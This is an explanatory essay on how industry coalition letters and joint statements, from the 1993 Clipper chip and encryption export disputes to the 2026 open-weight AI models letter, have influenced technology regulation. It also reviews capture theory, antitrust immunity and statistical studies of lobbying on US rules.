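# How industry coalition letters and joint statements have affected technology regulation, 1993 to 2026

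## What a coalition letter is and how its influence can be tested

A coalition letter is a public letter or joint statement on policy that several companies sign, sometimes alongside civil-society groups, experts or employees. On 24 July 2026, for example, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories urged US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not initially sign. The later list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

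Since 1993, rival companies have published joint letters in fights over encryption, net neutrality, export controls and AI. It is hard to know whether any of these letters changed a law, because officials rarely explain why they made concessions and the signatories usually lobby in private at the same time.

### Four kinds of letter

An official can learn more from some signatures than from others. When a firm signs a company letter, it takes a public position that customers and reporters can hold it to. The open-weights letter is mostly a company letter, although non-profits such as the Linux Foundation also signed it.

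In a trade-association letter, a body that companies fund speaks for them, so the letter reveals less about any one member. Pluribus News, in *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses*, counted at least a dozen technology groups working in US state capitals. Two of them, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, said their member companies have no vote on the groups' positions. Meta says on its website that it does not always agree with the organisations it belongs to. A company can therefore benefit from an association's letter and later disown it.

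Mixed letters have civil-society groups or academics among their signatories as well as companies. Their presence helps to counter the suspicion that the signatories only want money, but it makes the text less precise because everyone has to accept it.

Employees and experts also publish statements in their own names. Four days after the open-weights letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models of the time) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the signatories. No company signed the statement, but few readers will distinguish a chief executive's signature from his company's endorsement.

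### How a letter could change policy

Political scientists distinguish inside lobbying, meaning private contact with officials, from outside lobbying, meaning pressure through the press, advertising and the public. A coalition letter has features of both, because anyone can read it but its signatories address it to people in government. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024), a study of how technology firms tried to shape the EU's Digital Services Act, groups coalition building with the direct methods because firms use it to gain access to policymakers as well as authority for their views.

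A letter might influence regulation in several ways, though most letters probably work in only one or two of them. The simplest is by giving regulators information. Staff drafting a rule on software or chips often know less about the product than its makers do, and they may learn from a letter that their definition covers something they never meant to regulate.

An official can dismiss a single company's complaint as an attempt to gain on its competitors, but that explanation weakens when the competitors sign the same letter. According to Gorwa and colleagues, firms form coalitions both to pool money and expertise and to show policymakers a broad front, which may make their position look more legitimate. Rivals may also agree because a policy benefits all of them at the expense of customers or newcomers.

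A coalition letter can also provide political cover, which can affect a vote without changing anyone's mind. A legislator who already dislikes a bill may hesitate to oppose it alone, and a letter from well-known employers makes a vote against it easier to defend. This effect is the hardest to detect because the legislator would quote the letter whether or not it had affected the vote.

Companies can also supply the wording of laws. After California enacted a data privacy law in 2018, according to Pluribus News, industry lobbyists helped to write an alternative model, and more than a dozen states later passed versions of it. Most of this work happens in private, but a letter can suggest some wording publicly. The open-weights signatories, for instance, offered lawmakers a distinction between distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, and unlawful efforts to extract value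 from closed models. A phrase from a letter that later appears in a statute is a far better clue to the letter's influence than timing is.

Finally, publication attracts press coverage, which draws in legislators who had not been following the subject, and this can backfire. Gorwa and colleagues note that governments often leave obscure technical questions to industry experts, but once an issue becomes prominent, the mere involvement of industry can make a policy look illegitimate. A firm with good private access therefore has some reason to keep quiet, and a public letter can be a sign that private lobbying is failing.

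### Why rivals sign together and why some abstain

The economist Mancur Olson explained why joint action is difficult. A law that benefits a whole industry also benefits the firms that did not help to win it, so each firm is tempted to leave the work to the others. Small groups with a lot at stake overcome this problem more easily than large, scattered ones. According to ProMarket (2021), the economist George Stigler concluded from Olson's work that compact groups of producers will usually organise better than consumers.

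A letter makes Olson's problem much smaller, because signing takes almost no effort or money. The open-weights list grew from 25 names to 235 in nine days, by Willison's count. Because signing is so easy, the length of a list is a poor guide to how much the signatories care.

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four things that industries seek from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules on substitutes and complements, and help with fixing prices. He reasoned that firms often prefer entry control to subsidies, because subsidies attract new rivals who share the money. A complement is a product that sells better when another product is cheap. In Stigler's example, butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage the production of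 bread. A chip maker has a similar interest in encouraging free AI models.

Stigler tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to the road. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks competed badly over long distances) and where the roads were good. All three patterns appeared, together accounting for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. These results show a correspondence between interests and rules, as Stigler said, but they do not show what any railroad did. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are more telling, because they allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served a single railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

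Later writers called this theory regulatory capture, meaning that regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, rather than the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in their chapter on *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in that article. Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives the line about acquired regulation as the main example.

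"The industry" is also too coarse a unit, since a rule can help some firms and ruin others. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, model a regulation that raises every firm's fixed costs. The least productive firms close and the survivors gain their customers. For the largest survivors, the extra sales can be worth more than the extra cost, so large firms in the model lobby for the stricter rule. No firm in the model lobbies for a regulation that raises only the cost of each unit sold. Their analysis of US lobbying reports broadly fits the prediction.

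Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, gave the best-known account of how such a firm gains respectable allies. His example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they remove the legal competition for a day. The two groups don't need to meet. Yandle thought the arrangement worked best where there was a real public concern to address, so it is a misuse of the theory to dismiss that concern just because someone profits from the rule.

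Many firms also abstain because their interests differ from those of the signatories. Gorwa and colleagues observe that Microsoft, which sells mostly to businesses, often takes different positions from a consumer company such as Facebook. Anthropic published its own statement three days after the open-weights letter. According to Willison, Amodei wrote in it that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. The signatories had defended distillation as a common technique. A firm may also decline to sign because it expects the others to win without it, or because it would rather let an association speak for it. Some firms simply sign late, as OpenAI and Google did.

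### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who agree on a common course of action normally risk breaking antitrust law. In the United States, however, they can generally ask the government for something together without that risk, under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s.

The first case grew out of the same conflict between railroads and truckers that Stigler studied. A group of eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws that would hurt trucking, and the firm presented much of its material as the spontaneous opinion of independent citizens and civic groups. After the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks, forty-one truck operators and their association sued. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railroads.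 The justices held that antitrust law does not stop people from joining together to persuade a legislature or the executive, even if the law they want would restrain trade and even if their aim is to destroy a competitor. They added that people hoping for personal advantage probably provide much of the information on which governments act. They considered the deception unethical but irrelevant to the antitrust claim.

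They left one exception, for a campaign that is a "mere sham" to cover a direct attack on a competitor's business. Two later Supreme Court decisions set different tests for a sham, and the appeals courts have split over which to apply (Patel, 2024).

The protection also does not cover private agreements. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that holds wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a model safety code that many states and cities copied into law. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code, told them where to sit and how to vote, and won by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) the U.S. Supreme Court denied the steel makers immunity. The association held no official authority, and people with a financial interest in the result had taken part in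 its decision, so the steel makers' genuine hope of influencing legislation was not enough.

A September 2026 lawsuit concerns the same boundary. Subscribers to four AI services allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow down AI development, after their leaders publicly endorsed a proposal by Amodei. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the alleged deal among the companies, not to their asking Congress or the White House for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. By that distinction, a coalition letter that requests a rule is lawful, but a joint promise to behave as if the rule existed may not be.

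### Testing for influence

Researchers usually start with preference attainment, which measures lobbying success by comparing a group's stated position with the final policy. It is easy to score, but by itself it does not show that the group influenced the policy.

A coalition's success rate can overstate its influence. Suppose an agency drafts twenty rules in a year and abandons sixteen, mostly for lack of staff. Companies write joint letters against ten of the twenty, and the agency drops eight of those ten. The companies have an 80% success rate, but the agency also dropped eight of the ten drafts that drew no letters, so the letters appear to have had no effect. If the agency had instead dropped nine of the ten opposed drafts and seven of the others, the letters would seem to have helped, unless the companies had heard privately which drafts were already in trouble and chosen their targets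 accordingly. A success rate can also understate influence. A coalition that wanted no rule and got a mild one would be counted as losing, even though the rule might have been severe without its letter.

Five questions guard against the worst of these mistakes, and they fit a letter of 1993 as well as one of 2026.

1. What did the signatories ask for? The answer has to come from the letter as they published it. A request to support innovation will match almost any result; a request to delete a clause can fail.
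2. What did the government already plan? Success means little if officials had decided beforehand. Letters against a bill start with an advantage, because, as Pluribus News remarks, it is easier to stop or slow a bill than to pass one.
3. What changed afterwards? This means comparing drafts with the final text, and checking whether the change lasted.
4. What else could explain the change? The candidates include elections, court rulings, private lobbying, opposition from other groups, and new technology that makes an old rule pointless.
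5. Who gained? Gains may go to some signatories and not others, or to firms that never signed. A gain shows a motive, and it does not show that the beneficiary caused the result.

The answers lead to a verdict in two parts, the outcome and the evidence of influence. The outcome is won, partly won or lost, depending on how closely the later law or rule matched the request. The evidence that the letter itself mattered is documented if officials credit it or records show its influence, plausible if only the timing and content fit, and absent if even those don't.

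Good records exist for some regulations. Under notice and comment, the US procedure for making rules, an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule, usually with an explanation that responds to the main objections. For the Digital Services Act, Gorwa and colleagues drew on freedom of information requests and the EU's register of lobbyists. Officials' recorded statements about a coalition's influence still need some caution, since an official may thank a coalition out of courtesy or blame it for a retreat that had other causes. A lack of evidence also doesn't prove that a letter had no effect.

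California Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal proposed a bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. Technology groups warned in a letter that companies would "dramatically restrict content or cease operations for kids under 17". The Senate cut the maximum fine to $250,000 and raised the legal threshold, and Lowenthal shelved the bill because he considered what remained too weak. The groups got the outcome they wanted, but the account in Pluribus News makes it only plausible that their letter caused it. Although the order of events fits, the tech industry also lobbied on the bill in other ways, and the account includes no statement from anyone in the Senate crediting the letter.

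## What statistical studies find about lobbying coalitions

A single case such as Lowenthal's bill cannot show what would have happened without the letter. Political scientists try to get around this by comparing many rules or bills to see which coalitions get their way more often. They have been more divided about interest groups than economists have, according to a Cato Institute review of *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a book by Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors. Some approved of group lobbying as a way to represent citizens, while others thought it hid the rule of an elite.

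Few of the studies examine open letters. Most use comments on proposed US regulations, because agencies keep those on the public record. A comment co-signed by several organisations is the closest equivalent there to a coalition letter, though it usually contains more technical detail and gets less press coverage.

### Business comments and coalition size

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. It compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between its proposed and final versions. It found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments. Earlier research had found little sign of a business advantage. The study's method, a form of preference attainment, cannot show that the comments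 caused the changes.

Nelson and Yackee (2012), in *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change*, found that larger coalitions had more influence on federal rules, and that agreement among the members helped. A large, united coalition gives officials both technical facts and political information about how widely people share its position. However, coalitions that are likely to succeed also recruit members more easily, so a coalition's size may partly result from its expected success.

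In *Policy Influence*, a chapter of a longer work on public comments, Judge-Lord tested whether coalition size mattered on more controversial rules. He collected 58 million comments on nearly 45,000 sets of US rules and proposals from 2005 to 2020. He then selected 31 rules that had attracted a mass letter-writing campaign and 45 that had not, but on which the same organisations had commented. His team sorted the commenters into coalitions and scored each coalition from -2, if the rule moved in the opposite direction from its request, to 2, if the coalition got most of what it wanted.

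Coalitions twice as large scored about 0.2 points higher on this scale. Coalitions made up mostly of businesses did no better than others. Supporters of the proposed rule scored about 1.5 points higher than opponents, a much larger difference. When Judge-Lord compared the same organisation's results across different rules, the effect of size disappeared, but supporters still did better. His sample includes only finished rules, so it leaves out the opponents' biggest victories, in which the agency abandoned the rule.

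One of his examples suggests why the number of comments on one side matters so little. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to stop using measurements of larger particles in the air as a substitute for measuring fine ones. Of the 163 comments it received, 129 opposed the change, and most of those were short notes supporting a 63-page comment from an industry group. The EPA made the change anyway. It did grant the request of six state regulators, including Oregon's, who had asked only for time to adjust.

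### Business alone or a mixed coalition

Before a US agency publishes a major rule, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the text and can ask for changes. Interest groups can meet OMB officials during the review. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied the 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. They used plagiarism software to measure what percentage of each rule's text changed between the draft the agency sent to OMB and the published version.

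Groups had lobbied OMB on only 126 of these rules. Among those, each additional group was associated with another 0.6 percentage points of change in the text, and each additional meeting attended only by industry groups with another 2.3 points. These figures measure how much of the text changed, and the changes may not have been the ones the lobbyists wanted. Sometimes they were. For example, a pharmaceutical group asked OMB to delay the date on which a rule would affect an asthma drug, and the final rule allowed an extra year.

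Haeder and Yackee expected OMB to respond most when the groups lobbying it did not contradict each other. Their simplest measure, which recorded whether all the groups were of one type, showed no significant effect. When they counted industry-only meetings separately, they found an effect for those meetings but not for meetings with only public-interest groups. They concluded that public-interest groups lack the same influence. However, the estimate for public-interest meetings was about 5 points each, twice the industry figure, and so imprecise that the true value could be zero or more than 10. The results support the claim that unopposed industry lobbying is associated with change, but they don't show that it works better than unopposed lobbying by other groups.

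Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, found no advantage for coalitions dominated by business. She analysed co-signed comments on nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015, and measured influence by how many phrases a comment shared with the final rule. Organisationally diverse coalitions had more influence, as did larger and better-funded ones, but coalitions that crossed party lines did not. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), she gave Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union as an example of organisational diversity. She thought such coalitions do well because agreement between unlike groups is hard to reach, so it signals that a proposal is credible, and because the members pool different kinds of information.

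Even shared wording can mislead, because a comment that praises what the agency already intends will share words with the final rule. Dwidar checked for one version of this problem by manually deleting quotations of the proposed rule from about 225 comments, and the scores barely changed. Her finding on money is less secure, because in the 2019 interview, about an earlier version of the paper, she said that greater resources did not help.

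The findings about business conflict less than they appear to. Dwidar told the Niskanen Center that coalitions with businesses in them were rare in her data, so she had few cases to judge them by. Haeder and Yackee studied private meetings at the end of the process, where a company may not need unlike allies. Judge-Lord, who also found no business advantage, studied unusually contentious rules, while Yackee and Yackee studied quieter ones. Business seems to do best when few others are paying attention.

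Coalitions of dissimilar groups don't help all their members equally. In her dissertation, *Power to the partner*, Dwidar examined comments by more than 12,000 organisations and found that coalitions significantly increased the influence of mainstream advocacy groups. Groups representing minorities gained significantly only when their coalitions included more elite partners. If that holds for open letters, a small company that signs alongside Microsoft may gain more influence from the letter than it adds.

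Business groups also support some industries more than others. *Capital United?* (2017), by Kevin Young and Stefano Pagliari, compared how business groups responded to proposed regulation of different industries. Firms outside finance were especially likely to support the financial industry when regulators targeted it, since many of them depend on its services. The study measured agreement among business groups and does not establish that the united side won. Its finding is still a reason to look for customers among the signers of a technology letter, because a cloud provider's customers can object to a rule without appearing to defend the provider's profits.

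### Public attention and pressure campaigns

Judge-Lord counted a coalition as running a pressure campaign if it generated at least 100 form letters. Public-interest coalitions that ran campaigns had worse results, scoring about a point lower than those that did not. He does not conclude that campaigns do harm. Public-interest groups often campaign to recruit members or to build support for a later fight, while companies have little reason to campaign unless they expect to change the rule.

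His findings on Congress are weaker than the chapter's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress. In his regressions, however, each additional supportive legislator was associated with a difference of less than a hundredth of a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Public support did matter in one of Judge-Lord's cases. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed its "Do Not Call" rule against telemarketing in the early 2000s, the industry had allies in Congress, and officials expected to lose. Thousands of people sent supportive comments. Officials told Judge-Lord that this frightened off the legislators the industry was relying on. Congress passed a law the next year that secured the agency's authority.

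Some statistical evidence supports the idea that the industry might have won had fewer people noticed. Dwidar found that coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted less attention. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Both results come from agency rules, where details that few voters follow often decide who gains.

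### Why the status quo usually survives

Baumgartner and his co-authors studied Washington lobbying in general. They asked a broad sample of lobbyists what they had been working on and followed the resulting 98 issues for four years. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful sides.

The result is surprising if money buys laws, but the study's explanation is that existing policy already reflects earlier fights, so wealthy interests may have won much of what they wanted long before the study began. Existing policy also tends to survive because Congress has little time and opponents can stop a proposal at many stages. This tendency is called status quo bias. The study's main weakness is that its four-year window misses slow campaigns that succeed later.

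*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) compared interest groups' stated positions with the results of 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. It found that business groups did worse than citizen groups overall, often while defending existing rules when the Commission and the European Parliament wanted stricter ones. Business groups lost most clearly when citizen groups opposed them and Parliament had a full say. On less contentious questions, their success was closer to that of citizen groups. As in any study that compares positions with outcomes, some groups counted as losing may have averted a stricter law.

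The two findings are compatible because Congress and the EU have different default outcomes. In Congress, a stalled bill leaves the old law in place. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws and most of its proposals eventually pass in some form, so the draft becomes the starting point. Judge-Lord's 1.5-point advantage for supporters of a proposed rule fits the same pattern. Once an American agency has published a proposal and decided to finish it, the proposal is the default, and its supporters need only prevent changes.

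Historians give a different impression of which groups influence policy. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports how often policy historians credited interest groups with significant policy changes under each president. The historians often credited advocacy groups that claimed to speak for the public, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. These counts include only changes that happened, so they leave out any that businesses blocked.

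### What comments tell AI regulators

If coalition letters work by informing officials, companies should have an advantage on AI, because they know more about the products than any agency does. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They removed duplicates, mass mailings and anything shorter than two pages, which reduced the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment and checked its output against 101 documents they had marked up by hand.

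After adjusting for length, Tran and colleagues found that companies cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of companies, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources at about three times the companies' rate, but cited research no more often than companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and associations divide the work, with companies speaking from experience and associations making the legal case.

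The researchers had also expected companies to favour their own research, but found no reliable difference in how often each type of commenter cited itself. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and more of them were civil-society groups than companies. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with technical information. In their terms, civil-society groups tended to act as "honest brokers", who widen the options before an official, while companies acted as "issue advocates", who argue for a single option.

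Citations are an incomplete measure of information, though. A chip maker that describes how its own product works may tell an agency something new without citing anything. The researchers could not test whether this evidence changed a policy, because many of the proposals had not yet led to a rule.

An official reply to a comment is not proof of influence either. Tran and colleagues summarise a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so partly to protect the rule in court. An agency's mention of a coalition letter therefore counts as documented influence only if the agency also says the letter changed something.

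### Selection, and lobbying before anything is public

All these studies face selection bias, the distortion that arises when the cases in a sample differ from those outside it. Companies may pick fights they expect to win, as with the twenty draft rules, which makes coalitions look more effective than they are. The bias can also make them look less effective, because companies that have won in private have no reason to write a public letter.

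Haeder and Yackee tried to correct for this with a two-stage model. The first stage estimated which rules attract lobbying, using features such as a rule's economic importance and how long OMB spent on it. The second used that estimate to adjust the measured link between lobbying and changes to rules. Their tests suggested that the correction was not strictly necessary, but this method can only account for features the researchers recorded, which did not include a lobbyist's private knowledge that an official was wavering.

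A second difficulty is that most studies begin when an agency publishes its proposal, and much of the lobbying may be over by then. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, looked at 19 transport rules for which the agencies had asked for comments before drafting a proposal. She and her team surveyed 133 of the people and organisations that had commented. Almost 40% of those who answered the question reported private contact with officials, usually face to face, and about half of these thought it had a moderate or large effect. Private contact mattered even after she allowed for other kinds of pressure, and there were signs that it helped to get some proposals withdrawn.

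Of the 133 respondents, 91 saw the rule move in the direction they wanted, and 68 of those had wanted less regulation. But Yackee relied on people's own estimates of their influence, and those who got what they wanted are likely to remember their phone calls as effective.

*Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a study by Acs and Coglianese of 69 federal agencies from 2008 to 2014. When business lobbying rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between a quieter and a busier period, agencies proposed 25% fewer rules. If businesses had recently spent heavily on lobbying an agency and then opposed one of its proposals, the agency was almost certain to withdraw it. Acs and Coglianese think lobbying intimidates officials by showing that a company is able and willing to fight. Their data are observational, so agencies may also have had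 other reasons to regulate less in those years.

Officials anticipate opposition in other ways too. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter told the Niskanen Center that agencies write longer and less readable proposals when interest groups are watching closely and courts are likely to intervene. By the time a coalition letter responds to such a proposal, the agency and industry have already made their most important decisions. Comparing the proposal with the final rule therefore understates what industry achieved, and may credit the letter with changes that industry won in other ways.

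### What to expect from the cases

These studies suggest four conditions under which a coalition letter should do better.

- **Unity.** Letters should succeed more often when the affected companies agree and no comparable group opposes them. The support for this is moderate, since Haeder and Yackee's broadest test of agreement found nothing.
- **Diverse signatories.** A letter that companies sign with civil-society groups or customers should do better than one from a single industry. This rests mainly on Dwidar's work, and the members still have to agree on a specific request.
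- **Low public attention.** Letters on obscure technical rules should do better than letters on subjects that voters follow.
- **Defence of the status quo.** Opponents of a new law should win more often than its supporters. The evidence for this is the strongest, but once an agency or the European Commission has committed itself to a proposal, supporters of the proposal have the advantage.

A coalition that meets the last condition would often have won without a letter, so its victories are the weakest evidence that letters work. A letter that obtains a new right or reverses a settled rule is stronger evidence.

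## Encryption and computer export controls, 1993 to 2000

In 1993 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. This was an export control, a rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to other countries. Many software makers did not want the expense of producing two versions, so they also sold the weaker, exportable one at home. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* (Jarvis and Martin) therefore treats the export rules as a control on domestic encryption in practice. Companies that wanted the rules lifted were asking the government to reverse a settled policy, which is usually harder than stopping a new one. In April 1993 the government also announced a new encryption policy, which these companies opposed.

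### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but leave the police a way to listen in. Encryption had become cheap enough for ordinary customers, and officials feared it would defeat wiretaps. The chip's technique is called key escrow, because someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Denning and Smid, who supported it, described its aim in *Key Escrowing Today* as strong security combined with authorised government access.

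During a call, the two telephones encrypted the conversation with an 80-bit session key used only for that call. Each chip also held its own permanent key. The chip encrypted the session key with its permanent key, added its identification number and a checksum, and encrypted the bundle again with a "family key" common to many chips. It sent the result, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the conversation. Two escrow agents each held half of every chip's permanent key. Police with a court order could use the family key to read the identification number, obtain and combine the two halves of that chip's permanent key, recover the session key and decrypt the call. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, developed the technology. The government kept the encryption algorithm secret so that nobody could build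 a compatible chip without the access feature.

Three weeks after the announcement, the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group wrote to Clinton asking for a public dialogue. The executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, chaired the Working Group, which EFF described as a coalition of communications and computer companies, trade associations, and consumer and privacy advocates. The Working Group also sent 114 questions, which White House aide John Podesta answered in July.

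In a second letter on 6 December, the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group (1993), by then made up of more than 50 companies and organisations, offered a compromise. It would tentatively accept Clipper, but "only if it is available as a voluntary alternative" to the encryption products already on the market. Some privacy advocates disagreed. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR, 1993) sent Clinton its own letter quoting the concession. In January 1994 CPSR coordinated another letter, in which more than three dozen cryptographers, security specialists and privacy experts asked him to abandon the chip.

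The companies could accept an optional chip because it did not restrict their own products. Privacy advocates had reason to doubt that it would stay optional. According to Jarvis and Martin, the FBI had argued in a classified 1992 report for prohibiting encryption that the police could not read.

Meanwhile the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, had proposed adopting the chip's design as a standard for government purchases. It received comments from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. According to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), nearly all the industry and individual comments opposed the standard, though the notice does not give the number of supporters. Nineteen of the 22 industry organisations complained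 that the government had not yet explained how the escrow system would work, and 15 objected to the secret algorithm. EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals, so the total reflects an organised campaign as well as widespread dislike.

The Commerce Department adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. NIST (1994) stressed that it was voluntary and did not replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit system already in general use. NIST gave much the same answer to most objections about privacy and competitiveness, but it accepted several technical corrections, such as one industry commenter's request that each family key have a registered identifier. The EPA's rule on air particles had a similar outcome, with the agency accepting small, specific requests but not the mass objection.

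A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the access feature. His paper *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that the scheme depended on sending the government a copy of the session key at the start of each communication. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything that arrived without a valid-looking access field, but it checked validity with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random access fields until one passed. The call would then go through with strong encryption, and the police would find nothing useful in the field. NIST replied that government researchers had known about this weakness and accepted it, since a user would need "to invest substantial time and trouble" to exploit it.

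The chip failed commercially. AT&T, encouraged by commercial incentives from the government, sold a telephone security device containing it, but private customers mostly ignored the device and the Justice Department was the only large buyer. Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government but was probably not decisive. Jarvis and Martin point out that he published it in 1994 and that officials were still promoting forms of key escrow in 1997. None of the 11 insiders they interviewed named the discovery as the main cause. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told them officials knew the policy would fail without the companies' cooperation.

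The Working Group got part of what it requested. The chip remained voluntary, but the government adopted it while most of the industry's questions about escrow were still open. There is no evidence that the companies influenced the outcome, because NIST had proposed a voluntary standard for federal use in July 1993, more than four months before they made that their condition. The experts who asked Clinton to abandon the chip lost in 1994, but they later got most of what they wanted through the market.

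### Key length and key recovery

The dispute over exports was largely about key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. In the mid-1990s American companies could generally export only 40-bit products. A June 1993 survey by the Software Publishers Association, which represented more than a thousand companies, had counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used the 56-bit DES cipher, which American companies could not freely export.

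In July 1996 the administration revised its plan so that private companies trusted by the government would hold the spare keys instead of federal agencies. Officials also began to say "key recovery" instead of "key escrow", and promoted it as a service for customers who might lose their keys. In October Vice President Al Gore added an incentive. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products after a single government review if they committed to building and selling products with key recovery. They had to renew their licences every six months and could lose them if they made no progress.

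Eleven companies, including Apple, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and the encryption firm RSA, formed the Key Recovery Alliance that month to develop "an exportable, worldwide approach to strong encryption". It grew to more than 50 members, and an aide to Gore said the administration had "a critical mass of companies willing to work with us". But Jim Bidzos, RSA's chief executive, wrote in the New York Times in September 1997 that the FBI's proposal was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later told Jarvis and Martin that some members wanted to help and others merely did not want to rebuff the government. A company could join, get its export licence and still lobby against the condition attached to it.

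Others openly refused the bargain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) initiated a letter in which more than a dozen associations asked Clinton to "begin anew" on encryption policy. The signers included the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the Business Software Alliance and the National Retail Federation. Manufacturers and retailers buy encryption rather than sell it, so their signatures made the dispute look less like software firms arguing for their own interests. But the request was so vague that almost any new policy would have met it.

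In a study first published in 1997, cryptographers warned that a key recovery system on the scale the government wanted would weaken security and cost users a great deal. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group with industry funding, coordinated the study, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998). Jim Dempsey, who worked at the centre, said the study stopped the government from claiming it knew what it was doing.

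In 1998 technology companies, trade associations and advocacy groups launched Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that paid for advertising as well as lobbying. Its members wanted the government to end the export limits on encryption and impose no controls on it at home. They supported the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill, which would have loosened the export rules and barred the government from requiring key escrow. Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) notes that support for the bill grew late in the decade, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored it. But the House committees responsible for defence and intelligence rewrote it to protect the agencies' interests, and it never reached a vote of the full House.

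The administration relaxed the export controls in stages. In July 1998 EFF showed that a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 could find a DES key in 56 hours, and in September the government stopped requiring key-recovery plans from exporters of 56-bit products. On 16 September 1999 it announced that companies would be able to export encryption of any key length to most customers, and it issued the rule in January 2000.

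The security agencies kept some of their powers. Companies still had to submit new products for a technical review before exporting them, which let the NSA see what foreigners would be using. Exporters had to report many of their sales, needed licences to sell some specialised products to foreign governments, and could not sell to embargoed countries. The administration also asked Congress for $80 million for an FBI centre to help the police deal with encrypted evidence. The dispute over whether companies should have to maintain a means of access for the police remained unresolved and returned after 2013.

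### Why the government gave way

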